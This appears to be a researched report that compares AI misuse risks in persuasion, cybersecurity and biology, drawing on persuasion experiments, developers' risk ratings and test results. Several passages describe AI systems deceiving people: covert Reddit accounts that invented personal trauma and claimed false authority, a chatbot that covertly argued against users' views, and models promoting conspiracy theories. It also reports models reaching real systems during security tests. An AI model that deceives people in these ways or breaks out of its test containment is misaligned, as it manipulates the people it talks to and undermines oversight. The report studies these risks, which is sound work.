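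The weaker form of the claim is better supported. On the leading companies' own models, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference. The data also took about 8,400 hours of people's time to collect (56,283 conversations at the study's average of nine minutes each), whereas an exploit can be checked automatically. Once trained, the reward model can score replies with little effort, but its predictions may fail on arguments unlike those in its training data.

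Persuasiveness also rose, although as far as outsiders know, no one was aiming for it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version shifted them by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later stages of training. The 3.2-point gain exceeds the 1.6 points they would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power. The effect grew by more than a third in seven months, but two versions are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

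#### More facts, less accuracy

The most successful instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It worked better than telling stories or appealing to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

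When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims aren't what persuades people. But a model can still persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and found that the models could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. However, someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would not add that instruction, and could choose a model that refuses less often.

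### AI against debaters and canvassers

By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers in an online persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. Top performers could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

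| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

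Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and was about as good as a top debater. The AI's advantage might not hold in spoken conversation, where a listener can't take in 300 words at once.

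In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, about three times the 7 pence increase from talking to a canvasser. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 12 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also raises the fair objection that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict larger donations.

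#### How much persuasion grew

Linch cites earlier research, including a 2025 analysis of seven studies, that found AI and people about equally persuasive. AI thus went from roughly matching ordinary persuaders to clearly outperforming experts in about two years. Part of that change comes from newer studies using live conversation, in which AI does best. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that results in the older studies varied with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

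In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so persuasiveness depended on which company made a model as well as when it was released.

#### How long the effect lasts

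Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

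In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within a year, but a small part can last. This fading offers limited protection against attempts to influence an election, because the conversations could be timed shortly before the vote.

### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, people were paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

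Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is strong evidence that access to someone's attention matters more than persuasive skill.

The comparison has limits. A chatbot that waits for one economic policy to come up may have few chances to argue, so a company that steered conversations towards the subject might achieve more. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect presumably had little time to fade. Even 1 point could matter in a close election if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users did the same, although such a large operation would be hard to keep secret.

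Campaigns have had trouble getting people to talk to AI. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had a full conversation and moved by 13 points, about as much as in the experiments, the average shift across all the targeted voters would be only about 0.2 points.

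#### Covert accounts and influence campaigns

People were already using AI for covert persuasion by 2024, when OpenAI's first report on the subject described five influence operations that had used its models. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many used AI to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The clearest evidence that covert AI can persuade people outside a survey comes from a research experiment on Reddit. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the experiment, in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The accounts guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, and some claimed professional authority or invented personal trauma. Nobody had told the users about the experiment. Linch reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th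 percentile of real users at changing people's minds. But the experiment took place on a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, so its audience was willing, as in a survey.

More recently, Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that posted against US controls on chip exports, with no sign that they changed anyone's mind. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli argues that these had little effect, because Republicans spent about 90% of the money but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, since too many other things affect an election and most of the money bought advertisements rather than the long conversations that work in experiments. Much of the spending was also ordinary campaigning, not misuse.

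AISI studied whether chatbots leave voters misinformed. Its survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters found that the equivalent of 13% of eligible voters had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine. The experiment used ordinary chatbots, so the finding doesn't cover models instructed to mislead.

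Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning AI's persuasive skill into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. The evidence up to November 2026 supports that view for political opinion. It is a less reliable guide to fraud, where a criminal can profit from persuading one person in a thousand, even if the average person is unmoved. Some of this persuasion is already documented in cyberattacks, as phishing messages.

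## Which misuse risk grew fastest, and by what measure

Any ranking of which misuse risk grew fastest depends on the choice of measure, because researchers use different units for each risk. They measure security skill in hours of expert work, biology in test scores and laboratory outcomes, and persuasion in percentage-point shifts in opinion. Nobody can convert hours of hacking into shifts in opinion, even though the two skills overlap: a phishing message is an act of persuasion and often the first step of a cyberattack.

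### How the unit can decide the answer

The curve used to estimate time horizons shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the time horizon of successive versions of a model doubles every six months, and researchers give each version the same test, in which every task takes a human two hours. If k is 1, a version's success rate on the test is h ÷ (h + 2), where h is its time horizon in hours.

| Months | Time horizon | Score on the fixed test | Gain since the previous test |
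|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 33% | |
| 6 | 2 hours | 50% | 17 points |
| 12 | 4 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 18 | 8 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 24 | 16 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 30 | 32 hours | 94% | 5 points |

A model that improves at a constant rate can show a steadily doubling time horizon but shrinking gains in its test score as it nears the maximum. Comparing a cyber time horizon with a biology score therefore makes cyber seem to grow faster even if both capabilities improve at the same rate. Opinion scales also have a ceiling, so a person who starts at 70 out of 100 can move up by at most 30 points.

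Converting percentage scores into odds removes the 100% ceiling. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, the best score rose from roughly 23% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, so the odds of a correct answer rose about fivefold in three years. On its apprentice-level cyber tasks, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025, so the odds of success rose about eightfold in less than two years. The odds therefore grew roughly 1.7-fold per year in biology and roughly threefold per year in cyber.

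Comparing odds is better than comparing percentages, but odds are still not a common unit. If k were 2 instead of 1, each doubling of the horizon would multiply the odds by four instead of two. Odds therefore rise faster on a test where difficulty increases sharply with task length, even if the model improves at the same rate. Nobody has shown that difficulty increases equally sharply with task length in AISI's biology and cyber tests, and the periods being compared also differ.

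### When models passed human experts

Biology leads cyber when models are compared with human experts. Models overtook specialists on AISI's written biology questions in early 2024, more than a year before any model completed one of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks.

AI models' lead over experts in biology has since become very large on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 322 virology questions, in which an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if its refusals count as correct.

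In persuasion, models had roughly matched ordinary people by 2025 and clearly beat elite debaters in experiments published in 2026, at least in text. Cybersecurity has no equally direct comparison with people. AISI has not published the share of its expert-level cyber tasks that experienced people solve. Mythos Preview scored 73% on these tasks in April 2026, which would be better than human experts if they typically solve 60% of them and worse if they solve 95%.

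The early date at which models overtook specialists in biology is well established, but it is weak evidence of fast growth. In 2022 models were already within 15 percentage points of the specialists' 38%, while in security they were much further from expert level. The date when models overtake experts depends on the models' starting point, their growth rate and the experts' score, and only the growth rate is relevant to which skill grew fastest.

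### When developers declared thresholds crossed

Developers' safety frameworks come closer to a common scale, because a single company applies the same labels to several fields. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model rates High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, according to Irregular, signs that a model could remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations may be enough for a High rating.

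The table shows how OpenAI rated selected models when it released them.

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, as a precaution |
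| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical |

By this measure, cybersecurity rose faster than biology, although biology reached High about seven months earlier. Cybersecurity went from High to Critical in another seven months, while biology stayed at High for the 16 months that the table covers.

The two High ratings are fairly comparable because OpenAI gave both without proof that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that its 2025 model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to text preserved by the change-tracking site ConductAtlas. It acknowledged the same about the High threshold in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its response as "a precautionary approach" in that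 case too.

The evidence for the Critical rating is stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after further tests, it said it believed that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. The rating also marked a change from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests had found that Sol could discover vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

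#### Unequal steps

The step from High to Critical may be longer in biology than in cybersecurity, where a tester can observe on computers everything that Critical requires. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

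In biology, a Critical rating means that a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Part of that process takes place in a laboratory. An improvement in cybersecurity could therefore reach the Critical rating while an equally impressive improvement in biology left the biology rating unchanged.

OpenAI's biological capability ratings also depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI relied on internal discussions, a survey of 14 outside experts and other evidence to decide what scores would suggest Critical capability. It rated GPT-6 Astra High, although the model exceeded the warning level on only three of the four tests used for that rating. On the fourth, about errors in published laboratory procedures, the model scored 41.4%, below the 54% that marks a strong human expert. OpenAI adds that laboratory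 studies of uplift could eventually change its conclusion.

AISI's support for Astra's Critical rating after the Zero Energy tests matters more than OpenAI's possible motives. A company might exaggerate a rating to advertise a powerful model, but OpenAI also had a reason to avoid this one because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the latest models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't.

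#### Other developers and persuasion

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is consistent with biology's early lead, but it doesn't show which risk was greater, because Anthropic's policy at the time had no equivalent formal threshold for cyberattacks.

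Google DeepMind's decisions came in the opposite order from OpenAI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that August. These alerts meant that a model was approaching a threshold, not that it had crossed one. Still, the difference suggests that the order in OpenAI's table partly reflects where OpenAI set its thresholds.

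Persuasion has no comparable history of ratings. Longterm Wiki lists it among the categories in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI removed it in 2025, and the GPT-6 Astra card has ratings only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The lack of an OpenAI rating is therefore not evidence that persuasive skill grew slowly.

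Cyber leads on the speed of threshold decisions, but only moderately firmly, because the decisive evidence comes from one company's labels.

### The same two models in both fields

The test results behind those labels are more informative. OpenAI and outside testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra many of the same tests in both fields. Comparing these two models shows the change in each field over the same period and for the same developer, although the units still differ.

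| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | |
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy: completed attempts that succeeded | 0% | 100% |
| **Biology** | | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| ReproBAIT: rebuilding published biological AI tools | 69% | 83% |
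| Predicting how mutations change a protein (OpenAI's warning level: 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells assemble (0.60) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting whether coronaviruses enter cells (0.75) | 0.43 | 0.45 |

All three security results rose sharply. In biology, two of the six results rose clearly, one fell and three barely moved. None of the biology scores was close to its maximum, so a simple ceiling does not explain the difference. However, some biological measurements are noisy, so even the best possible predictions may score well below the maximum.

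Models can use programming to approach both biology tests that showed clear gains. Rebuilding an AI tool is largely a programming task, and in the protein test a model can write code to find patterns in the supplied measurements. This fits the explanation that skills spread from programming, although the viral-shell test also allowed models to run code and showed no gain.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the pattern in biology. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found mixed changes and no distinct step change. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. By contrast, it was much faster than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

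This is the best available evidence that cyber capability was growing faster than biological capability by late 2026. It covers only one company's models over a few months and cannot show which field grew faster in 2024. OpenAI may also have put more effort into training these models for security, which would help explain the difference but not make it less real.

### How much models help people

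Uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they use AI, is a closer measure of misuse risk than a model's own test score. The most careful uplift studies are in biology. They found that AI helped beginners a great deal on written tasks but much less, if at all, in a laboratory.

In security, the closest evidence of uplift comes from comparing RAND's volunteers, who used chatbots, with the agent that later solved the same challenges with almost no human help. A beginner who can use such an agent gains nearly all of its skill, so the practical uplift could be very large. However, the agent experiment had no comparison group.

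Persuasion experiments usually compare an AI with a person, whereas a study of uplift would compare people who have AI help with people who don't. This difference matters little if a campaign can have the AI talk to people directly. In the charity experiment, for example, replacing a canvasser with an AI roughly tripled the effect on donations. A person who has to speak for themselves may gain less from AI help.

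None of this evidence gives a growth rate. To measure one, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with models from different years, using similar participants and tasks, and no field has a published series of such trials. Biology has the strongest evidence. For attack tasks that an agent can complete from start to finish, the uplift to beginners in security is probably larger than the uplift in laboratory work, but this judgement is based on two very different kinds of study.

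### Misuse on record

Offensive cyber capability has the clearest record of harmful use, including the PaperCut campaign and the attacks that prompted the FBI's alert. Most known political influence operations reached few people, and the amount of biological and chemical misuse is unknown. If persuasion includes fraud, however, its record could be much larger than the political cases alone, and a phishing attack would count as both cyber misuse and persuasion.

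It is less certain that cyber misuse grew as fast as cyber capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability". But a month earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. Linux developers alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

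This seems to conflict with Google's figures, in which the number of flaws exploited per month rose by about 70% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. Both accounts can be right, because that rise, though large, is smaller than the growth in flaw discoveries at some software makers. In addition, Google counts exploited flaws, while a national agency is more likely to notice changes in the number and severity of incidents.

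The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the number of incidents to rise sharply in the coming months. The agency has good access to evidence, but a forecast should not count as misuse that has already happened. Some real intrusions by AI should not count as misuse either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Those cases show capability and poor containment, but nobody intended harm.

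Cyber clearly leads in documented AI misuse, partly because cyberattacks are easier to detect. A company often discovers that its files are missing, and investigators can examine the server. Failed attempts to make weapons are much harder to notice, and a person whose opinion shifts after a conversation with a fake account may never suspect anything. The record is strong evidence that cyberattackers use AI, but much weaker evidence that they use it more than people with other harmful aims do.

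### Low starting points and cheap tests

Cyber capability grew rapidly partly because it started from a low level. If success on one test rises from 5% to 40% while success on another rises from 60% to 80%, the first has grown eightfold and the second by a third, but the second success rate is still higher. The contrast between cyber and biology in 2024 and early 2025 looked roughly like this, so growth rates could easily mislead anyone who wanted to know in which field models were more capable.

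The objection that growth started from a base near zero is weaker for 2026, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already strong at cyberattacks and GPT-6 Astra still did much better on the harder tests.

The effort needed to build tests is harder to adjust for. Testers can quickly replace security tests that become too easy. OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used to judge High cyber capability and adopted four public ones. Its second version of ExploitBench used flaws disclosed as late as August and was ready before Astra's release in early September.

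New biology tests usually need unpublished laboratory results, because a model may have read anything already public. OpenAI used a company's measurements of 411 mutations for its protein test. Another test used 30 days of daily genetic sequencing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test built from just 21 private experimental results that seven academics supplied. OpenAI is also considering retiring two older tests, out of its four for High biological capability, because models may have reached the limit of what those two can measure.

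Researchers keep producing harder security tests, while progress in biology can go unmeasured until someone does more laboratory work. This probably makes the gap in growth look larger than it is. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because scores on several newer biology tests changed little despite being well below the maximum. But those tests mostly measure how well a model predicts experimental results, which would matter more to an expert designing something new than to a beginner. A model could have become much better at guiding a beginner through laboratory work without scoring higher on them.

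The problem is worse for chemistry, where there is too little published evidence to rank the growth in misuse risk at all. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a joint rating but concentrates on biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A rapid improvement in chemical capability alone might therefore not change the rating.

### Growth, level and severity

Even if we knew for certain which misuse risk grew fastest, we would not know which is the most dangerous. Growth is how fast a risk changes, level is how large it is now, and severity is how much damage one event would do. These measures can rank the same risks differently.

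One risk can grow faster than another and still add less expected harm. Suppose AI raises the number of serious cyberattacks from 100 to 400 a year, and each does one unit of damage. Expected damage quadruples, rising by 300 units a year. Suppose AI also doubles the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that such an attack would do 10 million units of damage. Expected damage from biological attacks only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000 units a year, but the increase is more than three times as large as the increase from cyberattacks.

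If a biological attack did one million units of damage instead, its expected harm would rise by only 100 units, and cyber would account for more of the total increase. The ranking depends on a probability and a severity that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Test scores help slightly in estimating the probability, but they reveal almost nothing about the severity.

The fastest-growing risk can still deserve the most urgent attention, because defenders have less time to adapt. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Many of the remedies, such as quicker patching, are already known, but it is unclear whether organisations can apply them in time. Biological attacks, though rare, call for preparation long before any upward trend appears,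 because the first successful one could be disastrous.

Cyberattacks can also be much worse than the one-unit average in the example. An exploit for widely used software can hit thousands of organisations in the same week, including hospitals and power companies. Together, these attacks could do far more damage than if they were spread over a year, because the victims would compete for the same few specialists to repair their systems.
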